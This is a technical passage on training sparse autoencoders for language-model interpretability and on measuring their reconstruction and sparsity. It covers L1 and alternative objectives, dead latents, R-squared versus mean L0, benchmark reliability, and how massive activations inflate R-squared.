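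4. Compute the latents, the reconstruction and the loss, and work out the gradient for each weight. Remove the part of each decoder column's gradient that points along the column, since it would only change the column's length.
5. Update the weights with an optimiser. The usual choice is Adam, which uses running averages of each weight's recent gradients to set the size of its steps.
6. Scale the columns of D back to length 1, because even a sideways step makes a column slightly longer.
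7. At regular intervals, check the reconstruction error, the mean L0 and how often each latent is active. Revive dead latents if necessary, then return to step 2 until the loss levels off.

If the correction in step 4 were skipped and only step 6 were used, Adam's running averages would include changes in length that step 6 immediately undoes. Bricken and colleagues found that the correction lowered the loss by a small but real amount.

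They trained for a million steps, on just over 8 billion vectors, because in their subjective judgement more data seemed to make the latents sharper and easier to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-7B, a much larger model, for 300,000 steps with batches of 4,096, or about 1.2 billion vectors. They report that the loss generally stopped improving after just over a billion. The two teams used different models and settings, so neither figure is a general rule. A dictionary with many rare latents may need more data than the average loss suggests.

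Monitoring training is the least settled part of the method. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether training had worked but found no satisfactory one, so they considered several together, including the number of active latents, the damage to the model's predictions and a histogram of how often each latent was active. They say theory and experiments support their modifications to a standard autoencoder, but they did not rigorously test each one in isolation.

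### Sums, averages and the meaning of λ

Even on identically scaled activations, the same λ can mean quite different penalties, because programmers often average the squared error over coordinates instead of summing it. Bricken and colleagues do this while still summing the latents in the penalty. With 512 coordinates, their loss is

(1/512)‖x − x̂‖² + λΣzⱼ = (1/512)(‖x − x̂‖² + 512λΣzⱼ)

The factor of 1/512 outside the brackets multiplies the whole loss, so it doesn't move the minimum, and Adam largely cancels its effect on the size of the training steps. Inside the brackets, however, the penalty is 512 times as strong as λ alone would make it.

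Some programs average the penalty over the latents as well. With 4,096 latents, the penalty inside the brackets becomes 512/4,096 of λ, or one eighth. For a nominal λ of 0.01, the possibilities are:

| Squared error | Penalty | Equivalent λ with two sums | Amount subtracted from each active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sum | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Average over coordinates | Sum | 5.12 | 2.56 |
| Average over coordinates | Average over latents | 0.00125 | 0.000625 |

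The last column applies to perpendicular directions, as in the derivation above. Averaging both terms also makes the penalty depend on the size of the dictionary. If we double the number of latents and keep the nominal λ, each latent's penalty halves, so comparing dictionary sizes "at the same λ" also compares penalty strengths. Averaging over the vectors in a batch doesn't cause this problem, because it affects both terms equally.

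Rajamanoharan and colleagues divide the squared error by the number of coordinates and, for their ordinary SAEs on the two larger models, also by the average length of the activations. Their values of λ for Gemma-7B, which are mostly below 0.0001, can't be compared directly with the 2.5 that Suresh and colleagues list for their small model.

### Dead latents

During training, some latents stop activating on any input. When a latent is inactive on an input, small changes to its encoder weights leave its output at zero, so those weights get no gradient from that input. Its decoder direction gets none either, because it is multiplied by an activation of zero. A latent that is inactive on every input therefore stops learning. Changes to c, which all latents share, may occasionally reactivate one, but most stay inactive.

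The L1 penalty can push latents into this state because it applies the same downward force to every active latent, however small the activation is. By the formula above, a latent stays in use only if the part that the other latents leave unexplained along its direction sometimes exceeds λ/2. With λ = 0.6, training will push a latent to zero on every input if that part never exceeds 0.3. This is the case for many latents early in training.

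But a strong penalty is not the only cause, and it may not even be the main one. Bricken and colleagues link dead latents to high learning rates, small batches, repeated or redundant data, long training and the choice of optimiser. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained ordinary L1 SAEs with 196,608 latents on the residual stream of Gemma-7B. At layer 13, close to the middle of the model, the runs with a learning rate of 0.00075 gave these results:

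| λ | Mean L0 | Latents still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00009 | 14.3 | 98.4% |
| 0.00008 | 17.5 | 98.7% |
| 0.00005 | 22.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.00003 | 29.0 | 8.6% |
| 0.00002 | 56.6 | 16.2% |
| 0.00001 | 101.3 | 4.6% |

In these runs, the weakest penalty left the fewest live latents, about 9,000 out of 196,608. It should have left the most if the penalty were the main cause of latent death. However, the runs also used a method for reviving latents, so they don't isolate the effect of λ, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues call latent death unpredictable. Raising the learning rate to 0.001 at λ = 0.00005 increased the share of live latents from 25.8% to 65.2%, whereas Bricken and colleagues' list would lead us to expect a decrease.

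Counting dead latents also misses some that are useless but occasionally activate. In one of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs, the latents fell into two groups, one active on roughly one token in 100,000 and the other on roughly one in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the more active group were interpretable, but almost none in the rarer group were. Nanda found no dead latents in his replication, but more than half of the latents belonged to a similarly rare group, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of the latents in this group activated at once. A dictionary can therefore have far fewer useful latents than its nominal size suggests, even when none are dead.

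Resampling reinitializes dead latents. Bricken and colleagues did this at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 for every latent that had been inactive during the previous 12,500 steps. They measured the loss on 819,200 inputs and picked one input for each dead latent, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. They scaled this input to length 1 and used it as the latent's new decoder direction. They pointed the encoder weights the same way, with a fifth of the average length among live latents, and set the bias to zero. They also reset Adam's running averages for the new weights.

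The revived latent starts in a direction that the SAE reconstructs poorly, and its small encoder weights keep it from disturbing the other latents. Bricken and colleagues found that this worked better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random weights. Resampling still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training fail. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth after each resampling and raised it again over 1,000 steps. In their runs, resampling increased both mean L0 and reconstruction quality, which made it harder to compare settings.

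An auxiliary loss avoids these abrupt interventions. In Gao and colleagues' version, the autoencoder uses a group of dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live latents, and the training loss includes a small multiple of this reconstruction's squared error. The dead latents receive a gradient again and can gradually become useful.

### Gated SAEs

Shrinkage arises because one number, the latent's activation, both decides whether the latent is active and sets its strength. Sparsity requires a penalty only on the decision. Rajamanoharan and colleagues separate the two in their gated SAE. For each latent, a gate computes

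g = e·(x − c) + b₁

where e is the latent's row of encoder weights. The gate is open if g is positive. A second calculation sets the strength:

strength = ReLU(r e·(x − c) + b₂)

The latent's activation equals this strength when the gate is open and zero when it is closed. The gate and strength calculations use the same direction e, so the design adds only a positive scale r and a second bias for each latent. On the input (0.9, 0.2), two gates that open above 0.3 keep the first latent at its full 0.9 and set the second to zero.

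An open-or-closed gate is hard to train, because a tiny change to its bias usually changes nothing. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a loss with three terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣReLU(gⱼ) + ‖x − x̂₍g₎‖²

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second applies the L1 penalty to the positive gate values and leaves the strengths alone. If these were the only terms, the gate biases would receive a gradient only from the penalty, which always pushes them down. The third term balances this by passing the positive gate values through a frozen copy of the decoder, as if they were latents, and measuring the error of the resulting reconstruction, x̂₍g₎. This pushes the gates to stay open for inputs where their latents are useful. Because the copy is frozen, the shrunken gate values don't affect the real decoder, and performance got worse when the team removed the freeze.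 The extra decoding adds about 50% to the computation of each training step.

The team compared gated and ordinary L1 SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In the two larger models, they took activations from the attention layers, the MLP layers and the residual stream at several depths. They trained SAEs with a range of values for λ and gave the ordinary ones 50% more latents to make up for the gated SAEs' extra computation. They put the reconstructions back into the model and measured how well it predicted text. At the same mean L0, the gated SAEs preserved the predictions better at every site in Pythia-2.8B and at almost every site in Gemma-7B. At many sites, the gated SAEs needed half as many active latents to preserve the predictions equally well.

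They also measured shrinkage directly, by calculating how much the reconstructions would need to be enlarged to minimise the error. The gated SAEs needed almost no correction. For the ordinary SAEs, shrinkage increased with λ. With the strongest penalty at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, the reconstructions were 77% of the size that would minimise the error.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that the gated SAE corrects the shrinkage and also learns better encoder and decoder directions. In one test on the one-layer model, they froze an ordinary SAE's directions and trained only a new scale and bias for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the gated SAE.

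Another test weakens the evidence that gated SAEs learn better decoder directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders and used a stronger search algorithm to find the best latents for each dictionary. The best ordinary dictionary, from an SAE with a mean L0 of about 99, was then nearly as good as the best gated one, from an SAE with a mean L0 of about 20. Much of the gated SAE's advantage may therefore come from its encoder. They also note that ordinary SAEs tend to have many very weakly active latents, which raise the mean L0 without contributing much. Deleting these after training might close part of the gap.

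Better reconstruction did not clearly make the latents easier to understand. Raters labelled 342 latents from the two larger models as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, latents from gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, which is consistent with a small advantage or none.

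### JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK

The gated SAE's two calculations can be merged into one. Because they share a direction, the gate opens exactly when the strength calculation, before its ReLU, exceeds a threshold θ. The latent outputs its full strength above θ and zero below it. This function is called JumpReLU because its output jumps from zero to θ at the threshold. With θ = 0.3, an input of 0.29 gives 0 and an input of 0.31 gives 0.31.

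A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, without a separate gate. Its training loss can penalise the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations, so the penalty for an active latent no longer depends on how strongly it activates. The jump has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate gradient for inputs close to the threshold.

TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latents for each vector, avoid shrinkage because they have no L1 penalty. With k = 1, the input (0.9, 0.2) gives the latents (0.9, 0). The researcher also chooses the mean L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a full stop or the key word in a complicated sentence.

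BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch. With an average of k latents per vector and a batch of B vectors, it keeps the kB largest activations in the batch. Suppose k is 1 and a batch contains two inputs, (0.9, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.1), with decoder directions along the axes. TopK keeps 0.9 from the first and 0.3 from the second, which leaves a total squared error of 0.50. BatchTopK keeps 0.9 and 0.7, both from the first, and the error falls to 0.10. After training, researchers usually replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, because otherwise a token's latents would depend on which other tokens were in the batch.

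### Objectives in current use

Large public collections have mostly moved away from L1. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU. Exceptions include Goodfire's 2025 SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 65,536 latents and which Suresh and colleagues include among their L1-trained SAEs.

L1 remains common in smaller projects, where its simplicity matters more. Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026) compared a transformer with Mamba-130m, a language model that compresses all earlier text into a state of fixed size, in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They found no reliable public SAE for Mamba's middle layers, so they used an L1 penalty to train their own, with 768 inputs and 12,288 latents. Zhao's 2026 monograph on deep learning theory also presents L1 as a typical training objective for SAEs.

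Suresh and colleagues chose L1 over TopK and BatchTopK because they used the number of active latents to detect unusual input. TopK would have fixed that number for each token in advance, and BatchTopK would have fixed its average during training. In their small model, passages with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more distinct latents than clean text did.

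## Measuring reconstruction and sparsity with R-squared and mean L0

The final training loss is a poor measure of an SAE's quality because it depends on λ and on the units of the activations. Researchers therefore use R-squared to measure how accurately a trained SAE reconstructs activations, and mean L0 to measure how many latents it uses per activation on average. They compute both on activations held out of training.

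R-squared (R²) is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains:

R² = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Both sums run over all the activation vectors in the test set, and x̄ is the average vector. The top sum is the SAE's total squared error, and the bottom sum is the total squared error from always predicting x̄. R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for predicting the average, and negative for anything worse than that. Gao and colleagues report their errors as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 − R².

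The L0 of a vector is the number of its entries that are not zero. For N inputs,

mean L0 = (1/N) × (total number of active latents, counted input by input)

In a small example, two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the test set has eight activations: four are (0, 0), two are (1, 1), one is (1, 0) and one is (0, 1). The SAE has no biases and one latent for each feature, but it can activate at most one latent per input. It reconstructs six inputs perfectly and drops one feature from each (1, 1), so its total squared error is 2. The total squared distance from the mean activation, (0.375, 0.375), is 3.75, so R² is 1 − 2/3.75, or about 0.47, and the FVU is about 0.53. One latent is active on four of the eight inputs and none on the other four, so mean L0 is 0.5.

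### Different formulas under the same names

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and scored them by "explained variance", which they define as 1 − ‖x − x̂‖²/‖x‖². Unlike R², this formula doesn't subtract the average vector from x in the denominator. If the average has a squared length of 9 and the variance around it is 1, always predicting the average scores 0.9, although its R² is 0. On the same data, an SAE with an R² of 0.5 would score 0.95.

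The meaning of L0 also varies. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) uses it for the fraction of latents that are zero, so a higher value means a sparser SAE, whereas a higher L0 usually means a less sparse one. The paper's values run from 0.92 to 1.00, and two decimal places are too few to show some differences in sparsity near 1.00. In a dictionary of 6,144 latents, any number of active latents up to 30 gives a fraction that rounds to 1.00.

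Even with the standard formula for R², the result depends on how we combine the coordinates. Suppose an activation has two coordinates with variances of 10,000 and 1, and the SAE's average squared errors on them are 100 and 0.5. The formula above pools the coordinates:

1 − (100 + 0.5)/(10,000 + 1) = 0.99

If we instead compute R² for each coordinate separately, we get 0.99 and 0.5, with an average of 0.745. The pooled score hardly reflects that the SAE misses half of the second coordinate's variance.

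After standardisation, both variances are 1 and the errors become 0.01 and 0.5. Pooled R² is then 1 − 0.51/2 = 0.745, the same as the per-coordinate average. The same reconstruction can therefore have an R² of 0.99 or 0.745, so a reader needs to know both the averaging method and the scaling to interpret either number.

### The frontier

R² means little without mean L0. Sharma's aircraft SAE reached an explained variance of 0.9978 on test activations, but Sharma does not report how many latents were active. The SAE had 8,192 latents for vectors of 768 coordinates. An SAE could reconstruct every such vector perfectly with only 1,536 latents, using one for each coordinate's positive values and one for its negative values. About 768 latents would then be active at once, which is not meaningfully sparse, and the reported score doesn't rule out a solution close to this one.

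Researchers usually train several SAEs that differ only in λ, measure both numbers on the same held-out activations, and plot R² against mean L0. A stronger penalty reduces both the number of active latents and R². An SAE lies on the frontier if no other SAE reaches the same R² with fewer active latents or a higher R² with the same number. We compare two training methods by reading R² from their curves at the same mean L0.

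Filus and Pokuciński trained TopK SAEs on the outputs of three image models. With dictionaries twice as large as the input, they obtained these values of R²:

| Active latents | DINOv3 | CLIP | BLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

For CLIP, going from 10 to 32 active latents adds 0.14 to R², but going from 32 to 64 adds only 0.04. The DINOv3 curve is nearly flat from the start. An R² of 0.72 would be the best result in the DINOv3 column and close to the worst in the CLIP column, so no single threshold for a good R² applies to every model. A point can also fall below the curve because training went wrong. In dictionaries eight times the size of the input, R² for BLIP2 fell from 0.81 with 32 active latents to 0.79 with 64, and 12% of the latents in the second SAE were dead.

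Comparisons of frontiers were a large part of the case for replacing L1 in 2024. On GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents, Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs reconstructed better than L1-trained ReLU SAEs at the same L0, and about as well as gated SAEs. The gap between TopK and ReLU widened as the dictionaries grew. He and colleagues found that TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B needed about 50 active latents to match or beat L1 SAEs that used about 150. They attribute this partly to shrinkage and partly to the many weakly active latents that L1 leaves in place. But when GPT-4o rated 768 latents for how clear a pattern they followed, the ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of SAE.

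### Scaling laws

Gao and colleagues also measured how the frontier moves as dictionaries grow. For TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations, with n latents of which k are active, they fitted

FVU ≈ exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| Latents in the dictionary | FVU with 32 active | FVU with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
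| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |

With 32 active latents, a dictionary 128 times as large cut the unexplained variance from 42% to 30%. The number of training tokens until convergence grew roughly as dictionary size to the power 0.65, so each doubling of the dictionary took about 1.6 times as many tokens. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

The second term of the formula doesn't contain n and is about 0.20 for 32 active latents. This would mean that no dictionary, however large, could explain more than about 80% of the variance with 32 latents at a time. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which is very hard for an SAE to model.

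However, the formula can't hold for every dictionary size. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per input, but we would learn nothing about the model from it. A larger dictionary also has a better R² partly because it has more directions to choose from, which makes comparisons between dictionary sizes hard to interpret.

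### Comparing the score with PCA

PCA is a harder baseline to beat than the average vector. If an SAE has a mean L0 of k, we compare its R² with that of a PCA that keeps k components, fitted on the same training activations with the same scaling. The PCA's R² is the share of the total variance that lies along those components. Unlike PCA, which uses the same k directions for every input, an SAE can use a different set for each one. If the SAE's R² is no higher than the PCA's, this flexibility has not improved reconstruction.

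On sparse data, an SAE can explain much more of the variance than PCA does with the same number of active directions per input. Suppose there are 100 perpendicular features, all equally common, and exactly one is active on each input, with strength 1. The variance is spread evenly over 99 directions, so one principal component explains about 1% of it. An SAE with 100 latents can explain all of it with a mean L0 of 1.

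The earlier example of 100 standardised coordinates, with every pair correlated at 0.9, gives the opposite result. One principal component explains 90.1% of the variance there, so an SAE with a mean L0 of 1 and an R² of 0.90 would be no improvement on that component, although its score looks excellent.

Beating PCA at equal k is only a minimum requirement for an SAE, because an SAE's description of an activation contains more information. PCA describes an activation with k numbers, whereas an SAE also specifies which latents its k numbers belong to.

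### What the average hides

We can also calculate mean L0 latent by latent. If latent j is active on a fraction fⱼ of all inputs, then

mean L0 = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ

An SAE can have a mean L0 of 50 because 50 latents are active on every token and the rest are dead, or because it has 10,000 live latents that are each active on one token in 200. The first SAE uses a fixed set of 50 directions, as PCA does, but researchers want a sparse dictionary like the second. A histogram of the fⱼ distinguishes the two.

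Densely active latents are hard to interpret. A latent that is active on half of all tokens can't represent anything as specific as a court citation, and it may instead track something general, such as an overall direction in the data. A few of these latents can also account for a sizable share of mean L0. In an SAE with 32,768 latents and a mean L0 of 50, twenty latents that are each active on half of all tokens make up less than 0.1% of the dictionary but contribute 10 to mean L0, a fifth of the total.

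He and colleagues checked how often the latents in their SAEs fired. They aimed for about 10% of latents to be never active in 100,000 tokens, and for fewer than 2% to be active on more than a tenth of all tokens. The 2% limit is too loose to rule out much. In their smaller dictionaries of 32,768 latents, 2% is 655, and if each of those were active on more than a tenth of tokens, they would add up to a mean L0 above 65. These SAEs had a mean L0 of 50, so densely active latents could have accounted for all the activations without breaking the limit. Reporting the share of mean L0 that comes from latents above some frequency would be more informative.

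The smallest dictionaries inevitably have dense latents at high L0, because the average firing frequency is mean L0 divided by the number of latents. One of Gao and colleagues' SAEs had 2,048 latents, with 512 active on each token, so the average latent was active on a quarter of tokens.

The mean also hides differences between tokens. Except in TopK SAEs, a mean L0 of 50 might come from 10 active latents on half the tokens and 90 on the other half. Mean L0 can also shift with the type of text. He et al. trained TopK SAEs on passages of 1,024 tokens, then converted them to use a fixed threshold, which lets the number of active latents vary. When they ran the converted SAEs on documents of 8,192 tokens, mean L0 rose from 50 to 55, and the error at the end of the documents was 12% higher than on the training data.

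### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

R² weights all variance equally, but the directions that vary most may not be the ones that most affect the model's output. Researchers therefore run the model on ordinary text, replacing the activations at the SAE's layer with their reconstructions before the remaining layers run, and measure how much the model's cross-entropy loss rises. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token.

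When He and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B with reconstructions from one of their larger SAEs, the loss rose by 0.162. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so this rise multiplies perplexity by about 1.18. In Cunningham and colleagues' experiment on Pythia-70M, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which corresponds to a rise in loss of 0.47.

Many papers convert the rise into a percentage called loss recovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as

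(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's original loss, H* is the loss with the reconstructions, and H₀ is the loss when the activations are set to zero. A perfect SAE scores 100%. But zeroing the residual stream wipes out everything that the model has computed so far, so H₀ is very high and almost any SAE looks good. If H is 3, H₀ is 13 and H* is 3.18, the SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss, even though perplexity has gone up by a fifth.

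The percentage of loss recovered can be misleading. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. The rise in loss, or this comparison of training compute, is therefore more informative than the percentage.

In Gao and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs damaged the model's predictions less than other SAEs with the same squared error. This supports measuring the model's loss as well as R². But the loss is an average over all tokens, so an SAE could miss a rare feature completely without changing the loss much.

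### Choosing a mean L0

The frontier shows how much reconstruction is lost at each level of sparsity, but it doesn't determine which level to choose. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a right value, and that an SAE below it learns the wrong directions. Researchers had long treated the choice as a matter of taste, as long as L0 was low.

In the eight-input example, the SAE with the two correct directions had an R² of 0.47. Suppose we keep the latent along (1, 0) and rotate the other to the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). The diagonal latent rebuilds both (1, 1) inputs perfectly. It rebuilds (0, 1) as (0.5, 0.5), and the resulting squared error of 0.5 is now the only error. R² therefore rises to 0.87, while mean L0 stays at 0.5. The data contain an average of 0.75 active features per input, but the SAE may use an average of only 0.5 latents per input. Under that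 limit, a latent that mixes two features gives a higher R² than a correct one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in SAEs they trained on artificial activations. One experiment used five features, with two active on average, and the first tended to occur with each of the other four. They started an SAE from the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. During training, the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first feature. When the first feature instead tended not to occur with the others, those latents picked up a negative component of it. In a language model, a latent for court citations might similarly pick up a negative component of every topic that rarely appears in legal text.

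They then used 50 features, with an average of 11 active at once. An SAE with a mean L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures of features. At 5, every latent was affected. The SAE trained at 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88, so a plot of the frontier would lead us to reject the correct dictionary. They also prove that the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low, so better optimisation would not solve the problem.

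Starting training with too low an L0 also does lasting damage. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually raised mean L0 from 2 to 11 during training, many latents stayed wrong, but when they lowered it from 20 to 11, the SAE learned the correct features. This supports the common practice of raising λ gradually from zero, which starts training with many active latents.

Nobody knows the true number of active features in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a measure that doesn't need it, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions overlap and the average goes up. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0.

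They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The average similarity began to climb steeply when they lowered mean L0 to about 200, and SAEs near that L0 also did best on more than 100 labelled sparse-probing tasks. Many public SAEs have a mean L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low.

The measure without labels and the test with labels agree, which is good evidence that a very low L0 is harmful but weaker evidence for an L0 of 200. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity stayed low over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure more for ruling out values that are too low than for finding the best one. There may be no single best value, since in an SAE with a mean L0 of 750, some latents appeared to be active too often and others too rarely.

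Karvonen and colleagues recommend a lower L0 range, 50 to 150, as a compromise. They found that a low L0 often made latents easier to interpret, while a high L0 improved reconstruction and results on several tests of whether separate concepts have separate latents. For blind discovery, a sensible procedure is to train SAEs with L0 values from about 20 to several hundred, discard those that fail to beat PCA or that depend on dense latents, and use the decoder similarities to exclude L0 values that are too low. The choice among the rest depends on whether the researcher cares more about readable latents or complete reconstructions.

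### Better frontiers and better features

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and mean L0 from 20 to 1,000. They ran eight kinds of test on each SAE. Below a mean L0 of 100 on Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK SAEs had the best trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had the worst.

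The Matryoshka SAE learns a small dictionary nested inside larger ones, so that the smallest has to reconstruct the activations reasonably well on its own. It ranked only fifth of seven designs on the frontier, but it came first on five of the eight tests when mean L0 was between 40 and 200. One of these tests measures absorption, in which a latent for a general property develops arbitrary gaps. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on a few of them because more specific latents activate instead. L1-trained SAEs had a poor frontier but scored best at classifying text with a single latent when mean L0 was above 200.

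Similarly, larger dictionaries improved the loss recovered and the scores for automatic descriptions, but for most designs they made absorption worse. They also lowered scores on SCR, the test that switches off latents linked to a distracting property. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good frontier is necessary but not sufficient. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments cast doubt on whether it is even necessary, at least when L0 is too low.

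This evidence is only as good as the tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of the measures in SAEBench, which Chanin had also helped to develop. First, Chanin ran each one five times on the same public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed of the test. Some of the results were:

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
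|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

SCR and TPP, the similar test for latents linked to one class, also failed more basic checks. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that training made them worse. Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and built one perfect SAE for comparison. On the usual version of SCR, with 10 latents switched off, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. Scores on the usual version of TPP had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends against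 using either measure.

This somewhat weakens Sarawatula and Klindt's case for whitening, because the largest relative gains they reported were in SCR and TPP. Their sparse probing improvement of about 0.055 is stronger evidence. It exceeds the 0.035 needed even when comparing two single runs, and sparse probing did track the true features in Chanin's artificial data.

The finding that Matryoshka SAEs beat designs with better frontiers also partly holds, since it doesn't rest on SCR and TPP alone. Small differences are less reliable. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, including ordinary sparse probing with one latent, a different variant ranked best in each of the three training runs.

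Squared error separated SAEs more clearly and consistently than any of the other measures. Researchers can therefore detect even a small improvement in R² at a given mean L0 with some confidence, but the tests that might show whether the features also improved are often too noisy to be conclusive.

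## How one dominant direction distorts R-squared and the features

R² can show small differences between SAEs, but in the middle layers of many language models it mostly measures how well an SAE reconstructs a single direction. Delisle and Tan studied this problem in ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 70B. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations. Nearly all of the variance lay along the first principal component (PC1), and the SAEs failed to explain a third of the variance outside PC1.

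### Massive activations

The cause is a handful of extreme values, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Each is a single coordinate of an activation vector. Their loose criterion is that its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four per passage, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. The values appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

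The model needs these values, but they hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero, LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average values didn't change accuracy.

One likely use of massive activations is to give attention somewhere to go when no earlier token is relevant. An attention head's weights must add up to 1 even then, and many heads put most of their weight on a token with massive activations, called an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that such tokens suit this role because the normalisation before each attention layer turns them into nearly identical vectors, whatever the original tokens were. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that models with a separate, protected channel for their answer rebuilt the same kind of outlier inside it, which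 also supports the view that massive activations have a function.

### How a few tokens dominate the variance

Suppose 1% of tokens lie 60 units away from the others along one direction, and the variance in all other directions adds up to 1. The variance along the first direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 60², or about 35.6. That is 97% of the total, although 99% of tokens have the same value along that direction.

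In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues proved a similar result for uncentred activations. They also tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing the first MLP layer's contribution to the first token. The length of that token's activation then stayed no more than twice that of the others, and the activations no longer collapsed towards one direction.

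Massive activations typically emerge in the early layers and shrink in the last few, so the middle layers are the most affected. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 explained 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 93% after layers 3 to 5, and 45% after layer 10. In untrained copies of the model, PC1 never explained much more than 5%. Across their ten models, PC1's share of the variance in the middle layer ranged from about 70% to 99.9%.

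Dropping the first token of each passage sometimes solves the problem. It reduced PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 small and from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. But it only reduced the share from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B and from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where other tokens also have extreme values.

### The inflated score

An SAE's error has one part along PC1 and another perpendicular to it, and their squares add up to the total squared error. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

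FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1)

In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, the error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term almost vanishes:

FVU ≈ (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1)

With w = 0.97 and 14% unexplained outside PC1, the reported FVU is 0.03 × 0.14 = 0.0042, or 0.42%. R² is then 99.58%. These numbers are close to the real ones for GPT-2 small:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | R² | Unexplained outside PC1 |
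|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAEs have the highest R² and the Gemma-2-9B SAEs the lowest, but the Qwen SAEs leave the most variance unexplained outside PC1.

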